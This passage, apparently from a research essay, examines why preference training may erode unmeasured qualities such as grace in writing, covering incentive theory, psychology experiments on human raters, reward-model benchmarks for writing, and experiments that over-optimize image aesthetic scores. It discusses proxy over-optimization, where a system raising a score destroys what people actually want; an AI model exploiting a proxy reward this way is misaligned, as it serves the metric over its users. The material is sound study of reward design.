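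That is an extreme case, since an hour on one task displaces exactly an hour on the other. Their more general formula allows for tasks that help each other. If the employer can measure the first task without error and cannot measure the second at all, the best bonus per unit of the first is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on the first and second tasks. $C_{22}$ is how fast the second task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is how fast it gets harder as the worker does more of the first. If $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C_{22}$ are all 1 and the tasks compete, with $C_{12}$ at 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If work on one task makes the other easier, with $C_{12}$ at −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, because rewarding the measured task also improves the unmeasured one.

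Some evidence from business fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent representatives. Their model predicts this pattern, along with lower commissions for the employed staff. This evidence is about people who respond to money, so it bears only indirectly on AI.

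Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply the result to AI systems in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They suggest that a designer may do better to weaken or omit the reward for a measurable task when the reward for another important task is unreliable or missing. For example, it is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly and hard to reward it for making room for other drivers, so a strong reward for speed could make the car less likely to let them in.

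Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss a limit of the comparison with human workers. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because law, custom and the fear of blame give them reasons not to break it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. A language model is somewhere between the two, since it is trained on a great deal of human writing about things like vases and condolences before anyone rewards it. Weakening the reward for helpfulness would therefore protect grace only to the extent that the model already wrote gracefully before it was rewarded.

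### When beauty survives

Beauty is safest when it doesn't compete with measured features for resources. The proof that optimization minimizes omitted features requires each feature to use up some of a limited supply. If two sentences are equally long and equally informative, choosing the uglier one frees no resources, so even a faint preference among raters is enough to favor the better one. Much of the grace in a letter comes from the choice and order of words, which needs no extra resources. But some of it comes from restraint, such as leaving out a third offer of help, which makes the letter less complete. Tranquility in a garden also tends to involve a tradeoff, since it usually needs empty space.

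Beauty can also survive if it improves along with something the score measures, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of tasks that help each other. Editing a letter for clarity removes clutter, which usually makes the letter more graceful too, but this link has to persist under optimization. Neth points out that the theorem on omitted features also covers a proxy that people chose only because it correlates with what they want. The proxy and what they want may improve together while there is slack, then compete once the budget is tight. For example, optimizing a condolence letter for clarity could eventually add headings and bullet points that make it less graceful.

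A score can be right about nearly every letter and still lead to a bad result. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no available state as perfect, a proxy that misjudges just one state can lead to the worst outcome. In their example, a railway junction has four possible settings. The proxy matches people's judgments of three but gives its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash, so an optimizer will choose the crash. In a larger system, the proxy could be right about far more than 75% of the settings and still have this effect. Cross and colleagues constructed these proxies for their proof and do not consider the most extreme ones natural. But a reward model that, like Sibley's man without taste, judges ordinary cases well and unusual ones badly could fail in the same way.

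The remaining protection is light optimization. In Neth's example, starting at (3, 3) and stopping after the first step in the table raises true utility to 6.58, which achieves about 90% of the possible gain and keeps all the beauty. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general version that they call Goldilocks' Law. It applies when a designer can convey only a limited amount of information about what people want. Under mild conditions, some proxy within that limit improves on the starting point if it is optimized weakly enough, but a sufficiently capable agent that optimized such a proxy fully would end in catastrophe. They weaken optimization by penalizing movement away from a starting policy, much as developers do in preference training.

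Such a penalty protects little when it is weak. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 2 points nearly eliminated the graceful condolence letter. If $\beta$ were 1, training with the same gap would raise the ratio of plain letters to graceful ones only about sevenfold.

Light optimization can also be unsafe. The path in the table uses up spare capacity before it reduces beauty, but the basic model doesn't require that order. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in the worst case an optimizer can immediately destroy a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, so that the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Even on the gentler path, happiness rises at every step from 3 to 4.25, so the proxy doesn't show when true utility begins to fall. Neth's suggested remedies, such as changing the proxy or stopping when things get worse, depend on someone noticing when that happens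 by other means.

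## Experiments on human judges

A human judge can catch a loss of grace or calm only if they notice it and their judgment reflects it. Psychologists have studied failures at both steps, mostly using consumer goods such as jam and posters. More recent studies look at people who judge AI writing.

### Giving reasons

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings of the same jams. Students who analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Analyzing reasons again moved choices away from expert opinion, here defined as student evaluations of the courses.

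A student who is happy with a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake, so it is fair to question whether people's judgments should match those of experts. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this objection themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and designed an experiment that measured people's own later satisfaction.

Researchers showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two showed paintings, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises. The other three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break." About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters, then each privately picked one to take home. Of the women who had not given reasons, 95% took a poster of a painting, compared with 64%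 of those who had.

About 25 days later, an experimenter phoned the women to ask, among other things, whether they had hung their posters, how much they liked them and what they would sell them for. Women who had given reasons scored about half a standard deviation lower on satisfaction than the others, although they had liked their posters just as much on the day they chose them.

Wilson and colleagues think people adopt whatever attitude their most easily stated reasons imply. The women listed about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but nearly as many reasons against the paintings as for them. Their ratings then followed their reasons closely. Over the next few weeks the reasons presumably faded and their usual taste returned. This account doesn't explain why women who gave reasons but still took a painting also seemed less satisfied later, since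 they should have had nothing to regret. With only 14 women in that group, this could easily be chance.

Training in art seemed to reduce the effect. Women who had taken few art courses rated the paintings 7.39 out of 9 on average if they gave no reasons and 5.56 if they did. Among women who had taken more, the averages were 6.25 and 6.50. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant at the usual level, and training had no detectable effect on which poster they took. An earlier study of political attitudes by members of the same group supports the idea more clearly. People who knew little about politics changed their attitudes after analyzing their reasons, but knowledgeable people did not. Wilson and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people's beliefs are mostly consistent with one another, so it matters less which ones come to mind.

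These studies are small, and much of the related evidence that Wilson and colleagues cite is their own. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel have made a teaching video based on the jam experiment, but it is not an independent replication. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is quite uncertain.

If the effect is real, it matters for guidelines like NVIDIA's, which required raters to justify each ranking and ruled out vague statements. A rater who would otherwise have picked the letter about the bees might look for a reason, find that "offers help with the funeral" is easier to write down, and pick the letter that offers help. This depends on the rater thinking of reasons before choosing, but people who know they will have to explain their choice may do that even if the form asks for the ranking first. Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score could have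 a similar problem.

The poster study also suggests that people can put something like tranquility into words, if only roughly. About 22% of the reasons concerned feelings or memories, such as "It conveys a feeling of calmness." That may be exactly what a developer needs to know about a garden plan, though a strict reviewer might reject it as vague. Wilson and colleagues also cite evidence that attending to a feeling without explaining it does not disrupt people's attitudes the way analyzing reasons does. So developers could ask raters to notice how a letter feels, record a choice, and only then explain it. Dropping the explanations would make it harder to check that raters had read the letters.

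### Judging side by side

Comparing two things, as raters usually do, can change which one people prefer. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and others saw only one, and all of them said how much they would pay.

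Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the larger one, while students who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the like-new dictionary. The difference among students who saw only one was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the shift in preference between the two ways of judging was highly significant.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. A second dictionary gives them something to compare it with, so the number of entries matters more when they judge the two side by side.

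To test this, Hsee asked 202 students about two CD players, one with less sound distortion and one that held more discs. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

| What students knew about distortion | What they saw | Offer for clearer sound | Offer for more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Both players | $228 | $204 |
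| Lower is better | One player | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, plus the usual range | Both players | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, plus the usual range | One player | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range of distortion on the market, they could judge the sound figure without a second player, and the reversal disappeared.

This is encouraging for paired comparison. A generic condolence letter may seem good to a rater who reads it alone, but beside the letter about the bees, it is more obvious that it could go to anyone. Comparison should help whenever raters have little idea how good a letter could be.

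An attribute can be easy to define but hard to evaluate without a comparison, like the number of entries in a dictionary. The look of an object can be hard to define but easy to evaluate on its own. Hsee and colleagues apply the same hypothesis in a thought experiment about a shop that sells two loudspeakers at the same price, where the uglier one sounds slightly better. Customers who compare them notice the difference in sound, and many buy the ugly one. At home they never hear the other speaker, so the better sound gives them no extra pleasure, but they have to look at the ugly one every day.

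A garden plan could be misjudged in the same way. Few people know whether thirty kinds of plant is a lot for a small garden. Thirty looks generous next to a plan with fifteen, so raters who compare the two are more likely to favor the longer list. The owner, who will live with only one garden, may find it crowded. Paired comparison is therefore more likely to help the graceful letter than the calm garden, at least when the rival plan has more of something raters can count.

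The CD experiment suggests a partial remedy. Before raters score a single letter, developers could show them examples ranging from lifeless to very graceful, much as Hsee gave students the range of distortion. Raters could then judge grace without comparing two letters, which might also draw their attention to length. It is unclear whether this would work as well for grace as for a number, since examples of graceful letters don't form a neat scale.

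Hsee and colleagues favor comparison for finding the objectively most valuable option, and separate judgment for choosing something that people will experience on its own. Users usually read one reply at a time, which is a reason to collect some separate judgments too. Neither method measures how people value something over a long period, though. People can enjoy a garden for decades, and its trees may take years to give any shade, but Hsee's students priced imaginary products within minutes, and even the poster study followed people for only a few weeks.

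### A taste for familiar wording

Raters of AI replies may also reward qualities that nobody asked them to reward. In their reanalysis, Chen and colleagues found that length and formatting correlated with ratings. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured a preference for familiar wording, which they call typicality bias. They expected this bias because psychologists have shown that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process.

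Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same request with the same correctness rating. They measured typicality by calculating how probable each reply's wording was under a base model, a language model trained to predict text, without preference training. Raters tended to find the more probable reply more helpful. Increasing a reply's typicality relative to its rival from one standard deviation below average to one above raised its predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points, depending on the base model.

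In four other preference datasets, the preferred reply was the more typical one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. These results are weaker evidence about people because the comparisons did not hold correctness fixed and GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one dataset.

Training can amplify the bias. Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as the true usefulness of a reply plus a bonus for typicality:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

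Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. They leave room for noise as well, but it does not affect the result. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, ideal training then gives each reply a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a stock condolence letter and a fresher one are equally useful, and the starting model is three times as likely to write the stock letter. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent on the starting probability is 2, so training makes the stock letter nine times as likely as the fresher one. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, the exponent is 4 and the ratio is 81. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.6, but their estimate can't be used directly in the formula because they based it on the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), while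 the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

When two letters are equally complete and clear, raters' choice between them can depend on their liking for familiar wording as well as their faint preference for grace. If the graceful letter is the more unusual one, the liking for familiar wording could outweigh the preference for grace. Sentences that are both common and graceful, such as "I was so sorry to hear about your father", are less at risk than the sentence about the bees, which would make sense in very few other letters.

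Replies matched on correctness can still differ in how well they are written. A base model assigns clumsy sentences a low probability, and raters are right to mark them down. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a sensible preference for fluent prose. To separate that preference from bias, researchers would need pairs of replies that careful readers consider equally good but that differ in how conventional they are.

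Stock phrasing has other causes too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used to turn one open base model into an assistant. But it also cites a study by Liu in which training on example replies preserved variety and direct preference optimization reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can make a model's outputs too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data. So a trite letter doesn't prove that raters wanted one, but if they did, collecting more judgments of the same kind will not help.

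### Lay readers and trained writers

Who the raters are also matters a great deal. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, almost all from leading master's programs in creative writing. The writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage on the same content, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

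When the models worked only from instructions and sample passages, the trained writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. The trained writers also agreed with one another much more, scoring 0.41 to the general readers' 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The models dated from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well current systems write. The trained writers came to favor the AI passages slightly after one model had trained on each author's complete works, so they did not simply dislike all machine writing. The more lasting result is that two groups of readers can rank the same texts in opposite orders.

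*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons that 28 trained writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organization and clarity, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. Three trained writers judged each pair, and the majority preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. The two papers use the same writing task, authors and models, so they are closer to one experiment than two.

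All the judges in the 2026 paper had to write two to five sentences explaining each choice. If Wilson and colleagues are right, this alone could have pushed lay judges toward qualities that are easy to name, such as clarity, while affecting the trained writers less. Repeating the experiment with half the judges giving no reasons would show how much of the gap between the two groups comes from the requirement to explain rather than from taste.

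Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar divide in five earlier datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They calculated 17 features of each story, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer, then looked at which features the model relied on. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more to the development of themes, variety of rhetoric and the emotional course of the story. But only 13 of the readers were critics or professional writers, and they judged different stories from the lay readers, using different questionnaires, so some of the divide could come from those differences.

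In preference learning, the choice of raters could determine which prose training favors. In the 2025 results, the AI passages were about 0.3 Bradley-Terry points ahead among general readers and about 1 point behind among trained writers. If a developer pooled the two groups, the AI passages would win overall unless trained writers supplied roughly a quarter or more of the judgments. A pool with one trained writer in ten would favor the prose that the trained writers liked less.

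It isn't clear that developers should side with the trained writers. Most people who receive a condolence letter are lay readers, and a letter that is easy to follow may be a kindness to someone in mourning. The trained writers were also young and from American writing programs, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared education. But the general readers agreed so little that their average preference is a poor guide to what any one of them would want. They were also comparing short literary passages, which is very different from reading a condolence letter about one's own father. A closer test, modeled on the poster study, would involve sending people letters written for them and asking a month later whether they had kept them.

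## Tests of whether reward models recognize good writing

Even if raters choose a letter for its grace, the reward model may not learn to score graceful writing higher. Researchers can test this by giving a reward model pairs of texts that people have compared and counting how often it scores the preferred text higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Reward models reach about 95% on the parts of RewardBench where one reply contains an error or breaks a safety rule. They do much worse when both texts are correct and differ only in how well they are written.

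### A test with the errors removed

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built one such test, WritingPreferenceBench. Two writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, from poems and fairy tales to eulogies and product manuals, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored responses from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit to publish, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 1 meant formulaic. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators favored the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. That left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

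They tested standard reward models, which only return a score, and reasoning reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Standard | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Standard | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
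| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The standard models averaged 52.7% across both languages. Fourteen general language models, asked which text was better, averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues conclude that current reward models mostly learn to detect errors, and that judging subjective quality may require reasoning.

The low average for standard models holds up fairly well. NVIDIA built AceMath to judge mathematics, so its failure on fiction means little. In the January 2026 version of the paper, AceMath's English scores also match Skywork-Gemma's in seven of eight genres. This is probably a copying error, since two different models would almost never agree so closely. But leaving out AceMath and Skywork-Gemma's English score raises the average only to about 55%. The exception is RM-Mistral, which scored 62.6% in English.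 That is far above chance on 1,200 pairs and as good as the larger DeepSeek reasoning model's score.

The results for single genres are much less reliable. Ying and colleagues cite AceMath's swing from 18.2% on Chinese poetry to 61.5% on Chinese role-playing as a sign of unstable judgment. But the Chinese poetry scores are consistent with a test set of only 11 pairs, which would make 18.2% two right answers. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, and with 21 systems and eight genres in two languages, chance alone should produce a few such results.

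The texts were also only loosely matched for length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although a few very long texts account for much of this gap. The medians were closer, at about 960 and 790. A reward model that favored longer texts might therefore beat chance without recognizing quality.

The annotators used a written rubric, so the test covers quality that trained people can at least partly describe. The rubric's signs of formulaic writing include a subheading on every paragraph and words like "quantum" outside a scientific context. The quality gaps were also large. Preferred English texts averaged 2.9 on the scale and rejected ones 1.6, so a typical pair contrasted publishable writing with writing that was predictable or worse. Two competent condolence letters could easily be closer in quality. The nearest genre to such a letter is functional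 documents, which includes eulogies, thank-you letters and meeting minutes. The standard models scored between 48% and 65% on that genre in English.

### The 81.8% score

The paper's summary gives 81.8% as the accuracy of reasoning reward models, but only one model reached that figure, and only in English. The three reasoning models average about 65% across both languages.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower score from a later test of the same model. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.8% on the English pairs, and its score on fiction fell from about 90% to 60%. The later test does not seem to have been harder in general, because the smaller DeepSeek model scored 57.4%, close to its original 56.8%. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could come from the prompt,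 the settings or a mistake in either paper. Their own system, which writes a rubric for each request and then judges by it, scored 63.2%, the highest of the reward models they compared. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the low 60s are a safer estimate of what reasoning reward models achieve on this test than 81.8%.

Newer general-purpose models have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 263 of the pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, Kimi-K2.6 55.9% and the much smaller Qwen3-32B 63.9%. Adding a rubric helped only GPT-5.2, which rose to 57.2%. With so few pairs, any of these scores could be off by several points, and more capable models have come out since.

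The models did poorly partly because their verdicts depended on which text came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.4% overall, but its verdict changed on 62% of the pairs when the order changed. Each of those pairs counts as half right, so the model must have been right on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same. Developers could improve such a judge by discarding its inconsistent verdicts. This would do little for GPT-5.2, whose verdict changed on 46% of the pairs and was right on only about 55% of the rest.

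### Reward models trained on writing

A reward model may fail to recognize good writing because a single score cannot capture writing quality, or because the model learned from comparisons about other things. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by training a standard reward model on comparisons of stories.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to a prompt and readers vote for the stories they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt, keeping only pairs in which the story posted later had clearly more votes. The longer story won in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Standard reward models trained on 43,827 pairs picked the more popular story in 78% of 2,480 new pairs. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7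 Sonnet, picked it in 73%.

So a reward model that returns a single number can learn a lot about which stories people like if it is trained on comparisons between stories. Unsuitable training data is therefore the more likely explanation for the poor scores on WritingPreferenceBench. The result also gives some hope that reward models can learn to recognize grace, although Reddit votes are a rough measure of literary quality. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that the preferred stories often had a twist or a clever joke, which may be easier to learn than restraint.

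The reward model's accuracy carried over only partly to machine-written stories. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst in each set. Crowd workers preferred the supposed best story 57% of the time and the supposed worst 41%, a small margin for stories from opposite ends of a ranking. The workers may have disagreed with one another, or the reward model may have learned what Reddit readers like in human stories and ranked machine-written ones poorly.

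Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used expert edits instead of votes. Their Writing Quality Reward Model learned from 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had revised, with each revision treated as the better version. It averaged 74.3% accuracy across five sets of comparisons. GPT-4o averaged 40.9%, mainly because it chose AI writing over human writing almost every time.

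The average overstates how well the model judges quality, because one of the five sets consists only of choices between human and AI text, and the model got 99.8% of them right. A commercial detector of AI text, which was not designed to judge quality, got 100% on that set. On the other four sets the reward model averaged about 68%. It scored 67.3% where people wrote both passages, and 51.0% on votes by the general public. The last score is close to chance and fits the split between trained writers and lay readers in the experiments on human judges, since a reward model can learn the experts' taste without being able to predict lay readers' preferences.

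Chakrabarty and colleagues also came close to testing whether their model fails like Sibley's man without taste, whose judgments went wrong when an object changed slightly. They applied the experts' edits to a paragraph one at a time and scored each version. The median score rose by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale with each edit, although the model had trained only on paragraphs with all of the edits or none. The model therefore responds to changes in single phrases. But most of these edits repaired faults such as clichés, and a model could learn to penalize clichés yet fail to lower its score when a change spoils a graceful sentence.

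Checks against new human judgments gave mixed results. Nine professional writers agreed with the model on 66% of comparisons between drafts. A single writer agreed with the model 55% of the time when the drafts' scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), the model's scores correlated only weakly with whether people had labeled a text as slop, at 0.25 for news articles and 0.15 for a second collection of texts.

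In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters compared 500 pairs of story continuations. A reasoning reward model matched their choices 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Standard reward models of three sizes reached at most 54.1%, even after training on story preferences. This is the best evidence that a score without reasoning is not enough. It conflicts with LitBench, possibly because LitBench had about ten times as many human-labeled pairs.

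None of these models could be expected to reach 100% accuracy, because experts disagree too. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports that when experts passed or failed 48 stories on particular qualities, their agreement was 0.27 for coherence, 0.44 for voice and 0.66 for theme, where 1 would be perfect. Accuracy of around 70% may therefore be closer to the limit than it looks.

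### When written reasons help

In the jam and poster experiments, people who analyzed their reasons made choices that experts, or they themselves, liked less. If reasoning raised a reward model to 81.8%, that would be a puzzle. The lower result from Xu and colleagues removes much of it, and the other comparisons point in different directions:

| Test | Model | Verdict only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
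| Fein and colleagues: Reddit votes | Trained on the task | 78% | 72% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues: five sets of comparisons | Llama 3.1 70B, trained on the task | 57.6% | 67.3% |
| Li and colleagues: screenwriters' choices | Qwen2.5-32B, trained on the task | 54.1% | 68.3% |
| Chen and colleagues: 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench | Qwen3-32B, not trained on the task | 61.6% | 63.9% |

The last difference is small enough to be due to chance. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, a standard reward model scored 67.7% on writing, and a model that generates its verdicts scored 62.4%. Ying and colleagues found almost no relationship between a general model's reasoning ability and its accuracy. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoner, scored 48.1% on their English pairs.

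Among the three trained models, reasons lowered the accuracy of the one that was already accurate and improved the two that were not much better than guessing. The poster study's explanation, that reasons displace a taste people already have, could explain both results. Poor reasons could override what a model has learned from tens of thousands of story pairs, while a model with accuracy near 55% has learned little that they could override. But these are only three comparisons, with different stories and readers.

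How people produced the labels may also matter. Reddit readers vote without explaining themselves, whereas the screenwriters had to justify their choices and the annotators for WritingPreferenceBench followed a rubric. A model that works through a list of criteria may agree more with the screenwriters and annotators because it follows similar steps, whether or not those steps lead to better judgments of writing. But giving general models a rubric helped only GPT-5.2, which suggests that this isn't the full explanation.

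The screenwriters' task also involved some checking, because a good continuation had to be consistent with the outline and character profiles that came with it. Step-by-step reasoning could easily help with that, as it does in mathematics, without helping anyone judge whether a sentence is graceful.

Finally, the reasoning models often had extra training. Li and colleagues first trained theirs on about 1,400 explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, selected because Gemini's verdicts matched the screenwriters'. The standard models learned from verdicts alone, so the 14-point gap combines the effect of reasoning with the effect of training on explanations. Chakrabarty and colleagues came closer to separating the two. Their Llama model scored highest, at 70.2%, when it saw explanations during training but gave only a verdict during the test. When it had to write its own explanation first, it scored 67.3%.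 For that model, the benefit seems to come from studying explanations rather than writing them.

A reward model can also reach a correct verdict for poor reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained a reasoning reward model and compared its critiques with those of human annotators on general assistant tasks. When the training ignored the quality of the critiques, 26% of the model's correct verdicts came with a critique that matched half or less of the human's core argument. Rewarding the model for covering the points a human would raise cut this to 17%. It also raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.6% on LitBench, and from 62.1% to 65.2% on the public votes where the Writing Quality Reward Model had done poorly. But a developer still can't rely on the critique to learn what the model is rewarding. The critique might praise a condolence letter for its restraint when the high score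 came from something else, such as familiar wording.

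## Experiments that optimize images and prose against a score

A reward model that picks the better of two letters 70% of the time can judge existing letters, but it is less reliable during training, because the assistant keeps changing its letters to raise the score and may end up writing letters unlike any the reward model learned from. This is easiest to observe with image generators, because researchers have developed numerical scores for visual beauty and can look at the pictures that result from raising them.

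### A score for beauty

An aesthetic predictor is a neural network that scores an image by how attractive people would find it. Developers train it on images that people have rated, and some predictors, such as VILA, also learn from users' comments on images. The score doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attractive picture of a horse scores well even if the user asked for a beehive.

Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, used one of these predictors as a reward for FLUX, an image generator that turns a long list of random numbers, called noise, into a picture that fits the prompt. They left the generator unchanged and adjusted the noise behind each picture over 500 steps to raise the aesthetic score. Every 100 steps, they also scored the pictures with ImageReward and HPSv2, two reward models that predict which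 pictures people prefer for a given prompt. The optimization never used these held-out scores.

When nothing restrained the optimization, the aesthetic score kept rising, but both held-out scores steadily fell and the pictures developed cartoon-like artifacts. Researchers call this over-optimization, which means raising a proxy score past the point where the quality people want starts to fall.

The remedy was regularization, a penalty much like the one that developers use in preference training. The optimization then maximizes

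$$r(M(x)) - \lambda L(x)$$

where $x$ is the noise, $M(x)$ is the picture, $r$ is its aesthetic score, $L$ measures how far $x$ has moved from ordinary random noise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. FLUX learned to make pictures from ordinary noise, so strange noise tends to produce strange pictures. With their version of the penalty, Hwang and colleagues reached a higher aesthetic score than with any other method they tried, and the held-out scores were better too. So at least some of the earlier loss did not come from a real conflict between beauty and other qualities. In the terms of Neth's example, there was still spare capacity to use up.

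It is hard to measure whether noise is ordinary. Random noise of this kind has an average of about 0 and an average square of about 1, but so does a regular checkerboard of +1s and −1s. When the researchers started FLUX from a checkerboard, penalties based on these averages left clear traces of the pattern after 10,000 steps. Their own penalty also checks frequencies, because a regular pattern is concentrated in a few of them while random noise spreads across all of them. They warn that a low penalty does not guarantee random noise, so even this penalty is only a proxy for randomness.

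Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, replaced the penalty with a stricter rule that reshapes every step to resemble ordinary noise. In 200 steps, the average aesthetic score rose from 5.99 to 8.91, compared with 7.13 for the 2025 method. The held-out score, this time PickScore, comes from a model trained on people's choices between pairs of pictures, and it went from 0.219 to 0.220. Variety across 1,125 pictures did not clearly fall.

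This is encouraging, since the aesthetic score rose a lot without a measured loss elsewhere. But if the pictures became almost three points more beautiful, it is a little odd that PickScore, a model of human preference, hardly changed. PickScore moves within a narrow range and also depends on how well a picture fits its prompt, so a flat result is hard to interpret. The gain could be real or mostly an artifact of the aesthetic predictor.

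### Training on one score or several

Both of these experiments adjusted one picture at a time, but Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained the generators themselves. They had each generator make 16 pictures for each of 100,000 prompts, then scored the pictures for overall preference, fidelity to the prompt and aesthetics. The fidelity score is the probability that another network outputs "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. They then trained each generator on pairs of better and worse pictures.

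The table gives results for one generator, Stable Diffusion XL. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the trained generator's picture beat the original generator's on a given score. A figure of 50% means training made no difference.

| Scores used in training | Overall preference | Fidelity to prompt | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference only | 61.1% | 49.7% | 64.9% |
| Fidelity only | 55.5% | 53.2% | 58.7% |
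| Aesthetics only | 54.1% | 49.6% | 83.1% |
| All three | 61.2% | 54.6% | 79.2% |

Lee and colleagues say that an image generator trained only on aesthetics follows the prompt less faithfully, and that one trained only on fidelity to the prompt makes pictures that lack beauty. They show this mainly with example pictures. One prompt asked for a cat sitting on a box with a drawing of an elephant on it. The generator trained only on aesthetics made the whole scene a drawing, although only the elephant should have been one.

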